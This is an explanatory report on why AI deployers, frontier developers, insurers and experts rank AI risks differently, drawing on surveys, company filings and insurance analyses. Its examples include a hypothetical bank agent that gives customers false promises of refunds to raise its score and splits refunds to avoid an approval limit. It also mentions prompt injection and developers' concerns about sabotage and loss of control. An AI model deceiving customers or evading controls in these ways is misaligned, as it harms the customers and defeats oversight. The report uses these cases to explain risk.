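# Why deployers and frontier developers rank AI risks differently

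## Who ranks AI risks, and what a ranking measures

Organisations that use artificial intelligence rank its risks differently from the companies that build it, and insurers and outside experts differ again. In *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026), McKinsey's survey of about 500 organisations, 74% of respondents called inaccuracy a highly relevant risk and 72% said the same of cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, by contrast, covers large-scale cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, manipulation of the public and loss of control over a model. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, quoted in The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*, thinks insurers could absorb one loss of $400 million but not the thousands of claims that a single AI provider's error might set off. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*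 (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts which harms would be most severe, and the experts put dangerous AI capabilities, a race between developers, and weapons and cyberattacks at the top.

Some of the difference in rankings may come from disagreement about how dangerous AI is. But the groups also have different roles and answered different questions, so their rankings could differ even if they held the same beliefs.

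### The chain from developer to public

A bank might want an AI agent on its website that answers customers' questions, looks up their accounts and makes small refunds without staff carrying out each step. It would buy access to the underlying model rather than train one.

The model comes from a frontier developer, a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Between the developer and the bank, a software firm may have turned the model into a banking product, and a cloud company may supply the computers. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the companion website to the expert study, calls the software firm a specialised developer and the cloud company an infrastructure provider. The bank is the deployer, the organisation that uses an AI system, whether internally or in what it offers customers.

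The customer who types a question is a user. MIT uses the term "affected stakeholders" for people who never use the system but are affected by its actions, such as a shopkeeper who loses a payment because the agent resolved a dispute in a customer's favor. It also has a category for governance actors, the legislatures, supervisors and standards bodies that write or enforce rules for the others. One company can hold several of these roles. Frontier developers, for instance, deploy their own models in chat products and in their own research.

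Suppliers' contracts often limit what they must pay a customer when something goes wrong. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), argues that these limits shift the remaining loss to deployers, and from deployers to consumers.

Insurers are outside the chain but take on some of its losses in return for a premium. *Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (2025), from the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, distinguishes first-party operational risk from third-party product risk. For the bank, a first-party loss would be the cost of a breakdown that sends every customer to the call centre at once. A third-party loss would occur if somebody else, such as the shopkeeper, were harmed and claimed against the bank. The bank's insurer also covers other banks, and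 perhaps retailers and hospitals whose products run on the same model, so a fault that costs each of them a modest sum can lead to many claims on the insurer.

Investors own shares in the bank or the developer, so they lose money when the company loses value. Outside experts have no such fixed position. Saeri and colleagues drew their panel from universities, governments and civil society, but also from industry, including risk practitioners at financial firms. The same bank employee could in principle fill in both a company survey and an expert survey, and give different answers.

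### What alignment means

An AI system is aligned to the extent that it pursues what its developers and users intend. Misalignment is the absence of that property.

Suppose the bank wants its agent to settle complaints, and judges it by the share of conversations after which the customer does not come back within a week. The software firm adjusts the agent to score well on that measure. The agent learns to tell customers that their refund is on its way, whether or not it has issued one, because customers who hear this stop writing. The score improves, but customers whose refunds were never issued go unpaid. Nobody at the bank or the software firm intended this. They trained the agent on a measure that usually, but not always, reflects whether complaints have been settled.

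Two other failures can look like misalignment in the complaints log. An agent that quotes last year's overdraft fee because its price list is out of date has the right goal but has made a factual error. An agent that reveals a balance to a fraudster posing as the account holder has a security weakness. Neither an updated price list nor a stricter identity check would fix misalignment.

McKinsey makes a related distinction between AI systems that say the wrong thing and systems that do the wrong thing, for example by misusing a tool or acting outside their limits. The two distinctions are separate. An agent can do the wrong thing without being misaligned, such as by sending money to the wrong account by mistake. The false promise of a refund is a case of saying the wrong thing.

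Another difficulty with the definition is that intentions along the chain can conflict. If the bank wants the agent to talk customers out of closing their accounts, an agent that obeys is aligned with its deployer but arguably misaligned with a user who wants to close one.

Frontier developers use the same word for much larger failures. OpenAI defines loss of control as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and lists misalignment with human intent or values as one possible source. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary rules for catastrophic risks, has an entry for misaligned systems in high-stakes settings. The entry covers systems that people rely on heavily and that have wide access to sensitive assets and some ability to act on their own and hide what they do. Anthropic worries about sabotage that makes a later global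 catastrophe more likely. It expects this to become possible first inside AI companies, where a model might influence how its successors are trained and tested. The complaints agent has neither the access nor the skill for such sabotage, but both cases involve a gap between what people intended and what the system pursues.

### Four things a ranking can measure

A ranking of AI risks can be based on how often respondents name each risk, how much they spend on it, how likely they think it is, or how bad it would be if it happened.

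Asking respondents to name their top risks is the easiest way to collect a ranking, but it measures how many people name each risk, regardless of how severe the risk is. If ninety banks out of a hundred name wrong answers, which they regard as a nuisance, and ten name loss of control, which they regard as ruinous, wrong answers rank first by nine to one. The result also depends on how many risks each respondent can name. Saeri and colleagues allowed each expert three top concerns out of 24 risks, so a risk that every expert placed fourth would have received no votes.

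Spending is a better sign of what an organisation takes seriously, but surveys tend to measure it indirectly. In *The state of AI in 2026*, another McKinsey survey, Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) asked which risks organisations are working to mitigate. A bank with a privacy department and a bank where one employee spent an afternoon thinking about privacy could both truthfully select privacy. The answers also depend on which risks are listed. The list runs from inaccuracy to national security but has no entry for misalignment or loss of control, and the nearest is "unauthorized or unintended action". A bank that had caught its agent making false promises could report it there, under inaccuracy or under reputation, and readers of the results could not tell which it had chosen.

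A likelihood estimate needs a time period and a definition of the event. Saeri and colleagues chose the five years to September 2030. For each risk within their competence, experts distributed 100 percentage points across five levels of harm: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. An expert could put most of the points on minor harm and still put five on catastrophic harm. This method records likelihood and severity separately, whereas a single score from one to ten would combine them. The two can still be combined afterwards to calculate an expected loss.

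Measuring severity requires a scale, and even closely related documents use different ones. Saeri and colleagues define catastrophic harm as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in damage. OpenAI, in the framework it wrote to meet Californian and European rules, counts a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses as a severe harm. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's own policy for the gravest risks, reserves "severe harm" for the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or for hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An accident that killed sixty people would therefore be severe under the first OpenAI document but fall well short under the second. On Saeri and colleagues' scale it would be "substantial", the middle of five levels.

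The experts' scale covered deaths and dollars, which can be counted, but also privacy, civil rights and democratic norms, which are harder to count. Saeri and colleagues concede that its levels may not be equivalent across kinds of harm. For example, they note that a permanent slide into authoritarian rule sits at the same level as a million deaths but might belong closer to a hundred million.

Researchers may ask organisations which AI risks they are mitigating, or ask experts which risks could kill a million people. Both results may be published as percentages, but one cannot be converted into the other. In a mitigation survey, 20% means that one organisation in five is doing something about a risk, while in an expert study it may mean that the panel puts the chance of catastrophe at one in five. A large share of firms may be working on a risk because it is grave, because it is common,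 or only because a regulator requires the work.

A person can answer the two questions differently without contradicting themselves. Misquoted fees deserve a bank's attention every week, but they will not kill a million people. A pathogen designed with AI might, but the bank can do almost nothing about it. A risk officer can therefore consistently put fees first on one form and the pathogen first on the other. The expert panel's order of top concerns similarly differed from its order by severity, although the experts chose their top concerns from all 24 risks and rated severity only in the fields they knew.

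Developers' safety frameworks set rules only for harms above some threshold, so they do not rank everything a developer worries about. Anthropic states that it also considers non-catastrophic risks important and addresses them through other policies, and OpenAI likewise leaves smaller harms to other parts of its safety work. If a framework does not cover wrong answers from AI models, that is no evidence that the developer thinks them trivial.

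### Risk to the firm and risk to society

If the bank estimates what its AI agent could cost it, it will count refunds, fines, legal fees and customers who leave. An estimate of everyone's losses also has to include those the bank doesn't bear.

The bank's total losses are sometimes close to society's, as when the agent overcharges a thousand customers, they notice, and the bank repays them. The totals differ when the people harmed do not know it or cannot claim. An agent that handles complaints less generously when they are made in imperfect English may do those customers considerable harm at no loss to the bank, unless somebody compares the cases. If a stranger used the same underlying model to help build a weapon, the damage to society could be immense, but the bank would suffer only as one business among many and would have little reason to list the event in its register of AI risks.

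Company filings can combine risks to society with risks to the business. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reported that Anthropic's papers for its planned stock-market listing warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic listed this danger to society among the risk factors, the section where a company tells prospective shareholders what could harm its business. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the filing has little about the risks to people other than investors, and calls for a second kind of prospectus.

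A developer can rank a risk very high for society and still accept a weaker duty for itself. Anthropic, for example, no longer promises to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level regardless of what competitors do. It argues that the overall danger depends on what all frontier developers do, and that the world could become less safe if a careful company paused while careless ones carried on.

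### Beliefs about danger and priorities for action

Despite the word "prioritization" in their title, Saeri and colleagues say they ranked risks by perceived danger and did not compare the costs and benefits of acting on each one. Their ranking therefore does not settle which risk to address first. As they point out, a catastrophic risk that nobody knows how to reduce may call for a different response from a moderate one that is easy to fix.

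The bank can require a member of staff to approve any refund above a few hundred pounds, which costs little and prevents much of what could go wrong with refunds. The bank has no comparably cheap way to reduce misuse of the model by strangers elsewhere, so it would make sense to start with refunds even if its whole board thought that misuse was far more dangerous.

Actors along the chain also differ in their power to act, which is why Saeri and colleagues asked separately who is vulnerable to each risk and who is responsible for dealing with it. They defined vulnerability by how exposed an actor's people and operations are to AI systems and how much a failure would harm them. They defined responsibility by the actor's obligation to act, its skills and resources for doing so, and its own part in causing the harm. The shopkeeper with the reversed payment is vulnerable but can do almost nothing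 to prevent the harm, while the frontier developer can change the model for every customer at once.

A deployer may leave a risk off its list because it doubts that the risk is serious, or because it thinks the risk is serious but regards it as the developer's job. One survey question is not enough to distinguish these reasons. McKinsey does somewhat better by asking respondents both which risks they consider relevant and which they mitigate, although a respondent who answers for a company will presumably take "relevant" to mean relevant to that company.

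## What companies that use AI report

McKinsey ran its AI trust survey with Stanford HAI, a Stanford University institute, from December 2025 to January 2026. They questioned people at about 500 organisations who were responsible for, or had expertise in, AI governance, risk management or AI investment. The sample has no responses from China. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives the answers for all fifteen risks on the survey's list.

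| Risk | Consider it relevant (%) | Actively mitigate it (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inaccuracy | 74 | 71 | 3 |
| Cybersecurity | 72 | 61 | 11 |
| Regulatory compliance | 63 | 53 | 10 |
| Personal privacy | 54 | 44 | 10 |
| Intellectual property infringement | 51 | 40 | 11 |
| Autonomous or unintended system actions | 44 | 29 | 15 |
| Organisational reputation | 37 | 29 | 8 |
| Explainability | 36 | 23 | 13 |
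| Equity and fairness | 30 | 22 | 8 |
| Resource misuse | 27 | 18 | 9 |
| Workforce displacement | 16 | 11 | 5 |
| Environmental impact | 14 | 6 | 8 |
| National security | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Physical safety | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| Political stability | 4 | 3 | 1 |

Every risk in the top five can cost the organisation money directly, through a bad decision, a security breach, a fine or a lawsuit. Damage to national security or political stability would mostly harm people outside the organisation, and few respondents considered either risk relevant. Physical safety may rank low because AI that drafts documents has few ways to injure anyone.

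The top risks were ranked differently a year earlier. Cybersecurity led with 66%, and inaccuracy, at 60%, was also behind regulatory compliance. Over the following year, inaccuracy rose by 14 percentage points, and the share of organisations mitigating it rose by 16.

McKinsey stresses that mitigation lags behind awareness, especially for intellectual property and privacy. In the table, however, the gap is widest for unintended actions, followed by explainability. An organisation can check AI output for errors with its existing staff, which may be why the two figures for inaccuracy are so close. It can do much less to explain the inner workings of a model it rents, so a wide gap is not necessarily a sign of negligence.

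For *The state of AI in 2026*, Tinkoff and colleagues surveyed a broader group of 1,719 people in 97 countries, from top executives to staff who manage nobody, between 4 May and 8 June 2026. They weighted the answers by each country's share of world GDP. For risks, they reported only whether organisations were working to mitigate them. Political stability, national security and physical safety again ranked lowest, each with less than 10%. The highest share for any risk was 56%, well below the 71% for inaccuracy in the trust survey. The trust survey's respondents work on AI governance, so they probably come from organisations that do more AI governance and know better what their employers do.

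The two lists also differ in ways that affect the ranking. Tinkoff and colleagues split cybersecurity into two entries, AI-driven social engineering (tricking people into giving access) and AI-driven exploitation of technical flaws. A respondent whose company works on only one of these counts toward only that entry, so each will tend to score lower than a single cybersecurity entry would.

Tinkoff and colleagues published the answers of "high performers" separately from everyone else's. High performers are respondents who credit AI with at least 5% of their organisation's operating profit and call its value significant. They reported working on more risks than other respondents, and were much more likely to be working on technical vulnerabilities and on unauthorized or unintended actions. There were only 92 high performers, against 1,429 others, so even if they were a random sample, a figure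 near 50% would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way. The direction of the difference is still plausible, because high performers also use AI in more parts of the business and so have more that can go wrong.

### How often something goes wrong

In the trust survey, 8% of organisations said they had experienced an AI incident, the same share as a year earlier. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2025* (2025), by contrast, 51% of respondents at organisations using AI reported at least one negative consequence, and nearly a third reported one caused by inaccuracy, according to a summary by the marketing firm Winsome Marketing.

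Most of the difference probably lies in the definitions. As Stanford HAI explains, the trust survey used the definition of an AI incident from the OECD, the club of mostly rich countries. Under that definition the development, use or malfunction of an AI system must lead, directly or indirectly, to one of four kinds of harm:

- injury or harm to people's health;
- disruption of critical infrastructure;
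- a violation of human rights, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

"Negative consequence" is a much looser phrase. If the bank's agent quotes last year's overdraft fee and a clerk corrects it within the hour, that is a negative consequence but not an incident. If the agent promises refunds that never arrive and customers lose money, that is arguably both. The 51% therefore better reflects how often AI causes trouble at work, and the 8% how often that trouble becomes recognisable harm.

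The respondents differed too. People in charge of AI governance should know of more incidents than the average manager, yet they gave the lower figure, though they may be reluctant to report failures in their own field. The lower figure also suggests that the definition affected the results more than ignorance of incidents did.

McKinsey reports that half of the organisations that had incidents reported three to five of them, up from 30% a year earlier, and that the share calling their own response excellent fell from 28% to 18%. But only about 40 organisations had incidents (8% of about 500), so a change of ten points means roughly four organisations. McKinsey also says that almost 60% had "satisfactory or negative" views of their response, but more than half of that group had chosen "satisfactory".

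Stanford HAI, by contrast, describes a sharp rise in incidents in both the AI Incident Database, which collects reported cases, and the OECD's count of incidents in the news. The AI Incident Database has 362 cases for 2025. This rise is consistent with the flat 8%, because a survey of companies about their own AI systems would miss most of the harm done by criminals. Several of the cases that Stanford HAI describes are of this kind, such as scammers who used deepfake videos to pose as the Chinese actor Jin Dong, or who cloned the website of a bankrupt fabric retailer.

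### AI among other business risks

McKinsey asked its respondents to compare AI risks with one another, while the insurer Allianz (2026) asked people to compare AI with other business risks. For its Risk Barometer, 3,338 respondents in 97 countries and territories each picked an industry they knew well and chose up to three of its most important risks from a list that also included fire, pandemics and war. Cyber incidents came first with 42%. Artificial intelligence came second with 32%, up from tenth place and 10% a year earlier, and business interruption was third with 29%.

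Allianz had renamed the category from "New technologies", which gave AI only as an example, since the previous edition. Anyone worried about AI could already have chosen the old category, but a respondent skimming a list is more likely to notice the words "artificial intelligence". The new label may explain some of the jump, although a threefold increase is hard to attribute to that alone.

Some respondents were not deployers. Allianz surveyed its corporate customers, brokers and trade organisations, and its own risk consultants, underwriters, senior managers and claims experts. The 32% therefore combines the views of people who buy insurance with those of people who sell it. AI's rank also differed widely between countries, which the overall figure does not show. AI ranked first in Australia and Brazil, fourth in the United States and eighth in France.

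The AI risks respondents had in mind were mostly commercial. The survey's examples were implementation challenges, liability exposures and misinformation. Allianz sorts the concerns into operational, legal and reputational risks. The operational risks include business interruption, "failed or misaligned systems" and errors that spread through automated workflows. Allianz does not define "misaligned", and the term could cover a system that merely fits badly with a company's processes. Allianz also warns that companies stuck in pilot projects may spend money on AI without getting any value.

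Allianz discusses some worries about AI under other headings, including attackers' use of AI under cyber incidents and the fear of an AI investment bubble under market developments. Although AI ranked second, 44% of the 1,084 respondents who answered a further question about their industry thought AI was bringing more benefits than risks, and 19% thought the opposite.

### What companies tell their shareholders

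Annual reports are a useful check on survey answers because companies and their directors are legally accountable for the reports, whereas a false survey answer has no consequences. British companies must describe their principal risks in a section that auditors compare with the accounts. American public companies must list their most significant risks in their annual 10-K filing, and if it is false or incomplete, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can penalize them or investors can sue.

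For *The AI Risk Observatory*, Jaworski and Sutton (2026) examined 9,821 annual reports that 1,362 UK-listed companies published from 2020 to early 2026. They searched the reports for AI terms and extracted 24,189 passages, each with the surrounding paragraphs. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, a language model, then labelled every passage. A passage counted as a mention of AI risk only if it attributed a danger or drawback to AI; mentioning AI in a section about risk was not enough.

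The share of reports that did so rose from 2.8% in 2020 to 41.2% in 2025. The model also sorted the risks into ten categories, and a report could appear in several of them. In 2025 the shares of all reports were:

| Category of AI risk | Share of 2025 reports (%) |
|---|---|
| Strategic or competitive | 27.4 |
| Cybersecurity | 25.7 |
| Operational or technical | 24.2 |
| Regulatory or compliance | 20.5 |
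| Reputational or ethical | 15.9 |
| Third-party or supply chain | 12.2 |
| Information integrity | 10.4 |
| Workforce impacts | 8.5 |
| Environmental impact | 2.9 |
| National security | 2.7 |

The 41.2% figure is more reliable than the breakdown by category. Jaworski and Sutton checked the model against 474 passages labelled by a person. The model found 97% of the passages that described an AI risk, and 82% of the passages it labelled as risks were correct. For the ten categories, they divided the number of labels that both the person and the model chose by the number that either chose. The average was only 0.33, where 1 is perfect agreement. The model tended to add labels that the person had left out, and many of these were valid when rechecked. The 2.7% for national security is therefore rough, but the true figure would have to be several times higher to put that category near the top.

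One person supplied all the human labels for the check and then reviewed every case where the model disagreed, with the model's answer visible. This may have made the model look better than it is. All the test passages came from large companies' reports published in 2023 and 2024, so the check did not cover smaller companies or other years.

Few companies gave details about AI risk. Jaworski and Sutton called a passage substantive if it explained how a risk arises and named a concrete response, such as a budget, a control or a deadline. By that standard, 67 reports, or 4.3% of the 2025 total, were substantive. Most of the others named an area of risk but did not explain how harm would occur or what the company was doing about it. The 4.3% somewhat understates how many companies gave any detail, because each report received the rating that most of its risk passages had, so a report with one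 detailed passage and four vague ones would not count.

Companies' annual reports almost never describe harm that AI has already caused. The model found passages about such harm in seven of the 9,821 reports, and when Jaworski and Sutton read them, they confirmed only four of the seven. That is a far smaller share than the 8% of organisations that told McKinsey about incidents. Jaworski and Sutton conclude that companies report incidents elsewhere, if they report them at all, and that annual reports are a poor source for counting them.

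Rules also affect what companies disclose. On the London Stock Exchange's Main Market, 57.8% of the 2025 reports mentioned AI risk. AIM, the exchange's market for smaller companies, has lighter governance rules. Only 6.4% of AIM reports mentioned AI risk, even though 30.4% described the company using AI. Smaller companies may have fewer AI risks and fewer people to write about them, but lower exposure alone is unlikely to explain a ninefold gap.

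American filings give a similar overall rate. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025), in *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, searched more than 30,000 10-K filings from over 7,000 companies for AI terms. The share of companies that mentioned AI in the risk factors section rose from 4% in filings for 2020 to 43% in filings for 2024. Of 385 keyword matches they checked by hand, only two had nothing to do with AI. They did not estimate how many mentions the search missed, and a company could mention AI in the risk section without describing a particular danger.

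Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues read 444 sentences from the filings of 50 companies: the ten largest American technology firms, twenty chosen at random, and twenty that had just mentioned AI as a risk for the first time without describing it as part of their business. Two researchers coded the sentences independently and agreed on 82% to 95.5% of them, depending on the category. Agreement was weakest for competitive risk, where it was only moderate after correcting for chance.

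Legal risks took up the most space, averaging eleven sentences per filing, followed by competitive risks with eight. Risks to society averaged five, mostly about cyberattacks, fraud, privacy and technical weaknesses. No company mentioned dangerous AI capabilities, and the detailed breakdown lists no company in the category for AI that pursues goals in conflict with human values. One category combines cyberattacks with weapons and mass harm, so it could include a mention of weapons, but the examples that Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues quote are about cyberattacks.

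The technology firms in the sample included Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind. They often blamed societal risks on other people's misuse of AI, and seldom on their own role in building it. Anthropic departed considerably from this pattern when it warned investors about existential risk.

Cybersecurity is near the top of every list in both the filings and the surveys, while national security is near the bottom or missing. The fear of falling behind rivals ranks first in the British reports and second in the American ones, but McKinsey's lists have no entry for it. Inaccuracy is less prominent in the filings than in the surveys, and the filings include it in the broader category of operational or technical risk. Wrong answers that employees have to correct annoy survey respondents daily, but companies may never need to tell shareholders about them.

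### Agents that act without permission

The risk closest to misalignment on deployers' lists is that an AI agent does something nobody asked for. The trust survey first included this risk in its latest round, where it ranked sixth of the fifteen risks by relevance.

The growing use of agents explains much of this concern, since a company whose AI only drafts emails has little reason to worry about unauthorised payments. Tinkoff and colleagues found that 40% of respondents at organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue were scaling up agents in at least one part of the business, up from 27% a year earlier. The share at smaller organisations stayed at 22%. The high performers, who worked to address unintended actions much more often than others, were also more than three times as likely to be scaling up agents in most business functions.

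Like an entry in the complaints log, the category "unauthorized or unintended action" doesn't identify the cause. The bank might find refunds that nobody approved. The agent may have confused two customers with the same name, or followed instructions that a fraudster hid in an email, an attack known as prompt injection. Or it may have learned in training that paying doubtful claims quickly improves its satisfaction score, and that splitting a large refund into small ones avoids the approval limit. The bank could file all three under this category, although only the third, in which the agent pursues a higher score, is misalignment.

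The heading also misses some misalignment, such as the complaints agent's false promises, because writing messages to customers is within its permissions.

Deployers can often protect themselves from an agent's harmful actions without knowing what caused them. In a 2026 survey of senior leaders at large companies by the consulting firm KPMG, reported by Cybersecurity Dive, 43% said they had barred agents from acting on their own in certain high-risk uses, and nearly 60% planned to have employees validate agents' outputs. A clerk who must approve each refund can stop an improper one whether it results from a mistake, fraud or the agent's attempt to raise its score.

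Such controls limit the damage from a misaligned agent, but they provide little information about its goals. The clerk sees the refunds the agent proposes but not the ones it should have proposed and didn't. Approval also takes staff time the agent was supposed to save, so the bank will be tempted to stop requiring it once the agent has behaved well for a few months. At that point the bank would need to know whether the agent can be trusted without supervision, which is an alignment question even if nobody at the bank calls it that.

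Worry about agents already affects what companies buy. In the trust survey, 62% of respondents named security and risk concerns as an obstacle to using agents at full scale, compared with 38% each for technical limitations and regulatory uncertainty. Respondents could choose several obstacles. The security and risk category could cover hackers, data leaks and misbehaving agents, so the result does not show that 62% are waiting for better-aligned models.

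### Whether the surveys can be trusted

McKinsey and KPMG sell advice on AI, and Allianz sells insurance. All three gain if executives think that AI is risky, that other companies are acting, and that their own company has fallen behind. McKinsey scores organisations on its own maturity model and reports that those which invest more in responsible AI get more value from AI. It concludes that this spending creates value, but the correlation doesn't establish that. Large companies have more money for both AI and responsible AI, and a company that already profits from AI can more easily afford to manage it well.

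A commercial motive would probably affect some results more than others. McKinsey has a reason to emphasise the gap between awareness and mitigation, because it can sell help with closing that gap. It has much less reason to put national security at the bottom of the list, because frightening risks can also sell advice and insurance. Some findings also go against the companies' commercial interests. McKinsey reports that incidents have not become more common and that the share of respondents who see any effect of AI on profits has not grown in a year. Allianz reports that more respondents see AI as a net benefit than as a net risk.

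The company filings are better evidence against the objection, because neither study of them comes from a consultancy or an insurer. The UK government's AI Security Institute funded Jaworski and Sutton, and Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues had a Dutch public research grant. Both studies find far more about competition, law and cyberattacks than about national security or dangerous capabilities. But filings have their own bias, because companies need only report what matters to the business and its investors, and their lawyers may prefer vague wording to an admission that someone could later use in court. A company that doesn't mention a catastrophe may doubt it will happen, or may just have no duty to discuss it.

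A seller's interests could also influence which risks appear on a questionnaire. Consultancies have most reason to list problems they know how to solve, and respondents cannot choose misalignment if it isn't listed. Jaworski and Sutton provide a partial test. They took 100 passages in which companies described AI risks in their own words and had the model create its own labels instead of using the ten fixed categories. It produced 107 different labels for the 96 passages it classified. After grouping the labels by hand, Jaworski and Sutton found no theme outside their original ten. They had designed those categories themselves, and "operational or technical" is broad enough to include a misaligned agent. Still, if companies had been writing about loss of control as a separate danger, this test would have had a fair chance of finding it.

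## What insurers fear

A bank that ranks AI risks considers what could go wrong in its own business. Its insurer has thousands of clients and can afford to pay for a serious failure at any one of them, as long as the others do not have the same failure in the same year. Insurers therefore worry less about which mistake an AI system makes than about how many clients the mistake affects at once.

### How an insurer judges a risk

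Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance per year of losing $1 million through an AI fault. On average it pays ten claims a year, or $10 million. If the faults are independent, meaning that a fault at one company doesn't make a fault at another more likely, the number of claims will usually be close to ten. The chance of more than twenty is about 0.15%, so with $20 million the insurer could pay every claim in almost every year.

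Now suppose that all 1,000 companies use the same model, and that the only danger is a fault in that model, which also has a 1% chance of occurring each year. Each client's risk and the average annual loss are the same as before. But in 99 years out of 100 the insurer pays nothing, and in the other year it owes $1 billion, of which $20 million would cover only 2%.

To pay in full, the insurer would need far more capital, which is money that investors put up to cover losses in bad years. Investors expect a return on that money, assumed in the table to be 8% a year. The table leaves out the insurer's other costs.

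| | Independent faults | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Average annual loss | $10 million | $10 million |
| Claims the insurer prepares for | 20 | 1,000 |
| Capital needed | $9.3 million | $917 million |
| Annual premium per client | $10,700 | $83,300 |

A company might pay $10,700 to be rid of an average loss of $10,000, but few would pay $83,300.

A correlated loss hits many firms at once through a shared cause, such as a fault in one widely used model. Insurers can cover some correlated losses, such as a hurricane that damages thousands of houses in a day, by passing some of the risk to reinsurers, which insure other insurers and can balance Florida storms against Japanese earthquakes. An AI fault is harder to balance if companies in Florida and Japan use the same model. The Geneva Association says such losses could hit several types of insurance at once, and CSIS compares them to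 terrorism or a pandemic rather than to ordinary liability claims. Kalinich of Aon thinks insurers could not absorb this kind of loss.

The example is extreme, since a faulty model would probably not harm every company that uses it. But even if it harmed only one in twenty, the insurer would face 50 claims, more than twice as many as it could pay with $20 million.

The insurer also has to estimate the chance of a fault, normally from past claims. Ten claims from 1,000 policies suggest a rate of 1%, but are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.5% to 1.8%. Car insurers narrow that range with data from millions of policies over decades, but insurers have few claims involving generative AI, and companies may replace their models within months. Past claims are even less useful for estimating the chance of a fault shared across policies. If such a fault has a 1% chance of occurring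 each year, there is a 95% chance that it won't appear in five years of records.

Whether a failure is correlated depends partly on its cause. If the bank's agent quotes last year's overdraft fee because nobody updated the price list, other banks are unaffected. But the agent's false promises of refunds came from the way the software firm trained it, so if the firm sold the same agent to 300 banks, it may have made the same promises to customers of all 300. Misalignment that arises in training is therefore a plausible source of correlated loss. Insurers seldom describe misalignment that way. The Geneva Association divides the AI risks of businesses into seven categories, none of which is misalignment or loss of control. Both appear only in an older classification reproduced in an appendix.

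### Berliner's nine criteria

The Geneva Association used nine criteria from Berliner's 1982 book *Limits of Insurability of Risks* to judge whether generative AI is insurable. Five are actuarial, two concern the market, and two concern society.

| Criterion | What insurance requires | Difficulty with generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Randomness | Losses happen by chance and are predictable overall | Without systematic testing, nobody can tell whether failures are random |
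| Maximum possible loss | The insurer can bear the worst case | Faulty code or misinformation could do harm across whole industries |
| Average loss | A typical incident costs a moderate amount | Fines and reputational damage can make incidents expensive |
| Loss frequency | Enough similar losses occur to estimate a rate | Past claims are few and uses of AI vary widely |
| Information asymmetry | The client knows little about the risk that the insurer does not | Insurers struggle to check AI systems and how clients manage them |
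| Adequate premiums | Premiums cover losses and clients can afford them | Uncertainty raises the price, perhaps beyond what small firms can pay |
| Acceptable limits | The policy pays enough to be worth buying | Insurers hesitate to offer high limits |
| Public policy | Cover is consistent with social values | Policies might pay for harmful or biased content |
| Legal permissibility | Cover complies with the law | Law on copyright, liability and AI is still changing |

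The Geneva Association concluded in October 2025 that, under traditional insurance models, generative AI violates some of the actuarial criteria but none of the others. It singles out maximum possible loss, average loss and information asymmetry. It considers older AI systems, which classify data or make predictions within a narrow task, relatively insurable.

The Geneva Association calls its assessment subjective, and some of its judgments are better supported than others. Its concern about the maximum loss is supported by the fact that one shared fault can cause losses for many policyholders at once. Its concern about the average loss is harder to support, because the Association also says there is too little historical data to estimate that average. It expects loss frequency to become less of a problem in the medium term, as claims accumulate.

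Information asymmetry exposes insurers to adverse selection and moral hazard. Suppose one bank has a clerk check every refund its agent proposes, and another lets its agent pay refunds without review. If the insurer cannot tell the banks apart, it has to charge both the same. Adverse selection occurs if the careful bank finds this too expensive and drops out, leaving the insurer with the careless one. Moral hazard arises if the careful bank buys the policy and then moves the clerk to other work because the insurer will pay for mistakes.

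Insurers of cyber risks have similar problems, but they can learn something about a client's defences from outside. In a contribution to the Geneva Association's report, Tomo Asaka of the insurer Tokio Marine points out that AI systems mostly operate inside companies, so outsiders have little public data about them. Asaka adds that models change as they learn, so it is unclear when an insurer should assess them.

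### What clients want to insure

In February 2025, the Geneva Association surveyed 600 people who make or influence their organisations' insurance decisions, 100 each from the United States, China, Japan, Britain, Germany and France, which have the largest insurance markets. All of them worked for organisations that already used generative AI and had bought or renewed insurance in the previous three years, so the results do not describe businesses in general.

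More than 90% of respondents to the Geneva Association's survey wanted insurance for generative AI risks, and over two thirds said they would pay at least 10% more in premiums to get it. Carrier Management (2025), a trade publication, reported that more than a quarter of American respondents would accept an increase of over 20%, while fewer than 40% of firms with up to 20 employees would pay even 10% more. The Geneva Association calls the willingness to pay surprisingly high and advises caution. Respondents could say they would pay more without having to do so, and the association's members are the chief executives of insurers, who would like to find a new market.

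More than half of respondents wanted to insure against cybersecurity risk, making it the most common choice. Liability to customers and suppliers came next, then disruption to respondents' own operations. But when the Geneva Association asked which generative AI failures respondents had experienced or heard of at work, the most common answer was inaccurate or misleading information, at 35%. McKinsey's respondents also put inaccuracy first among relevant risks.

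Respondents may consider inaccuracy the more common problem and still prefer to insure against cyberattacks. A company can pay for frequent small errors out of its ordinary budget, but a large loss could ruin it. The Geneva Association found that companies that had suffered severe AI failures were more interested in insurance, but that frequent minor failures did not necessarily increase demand. Companies that used generative AI more often were also more interested. The association sees a danger of adverse selection here. However, heavy users have an honest reason to want more cover, and they would be a problem for insurers only if insurers could not identify them and charge them more.

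### What underwriters expect

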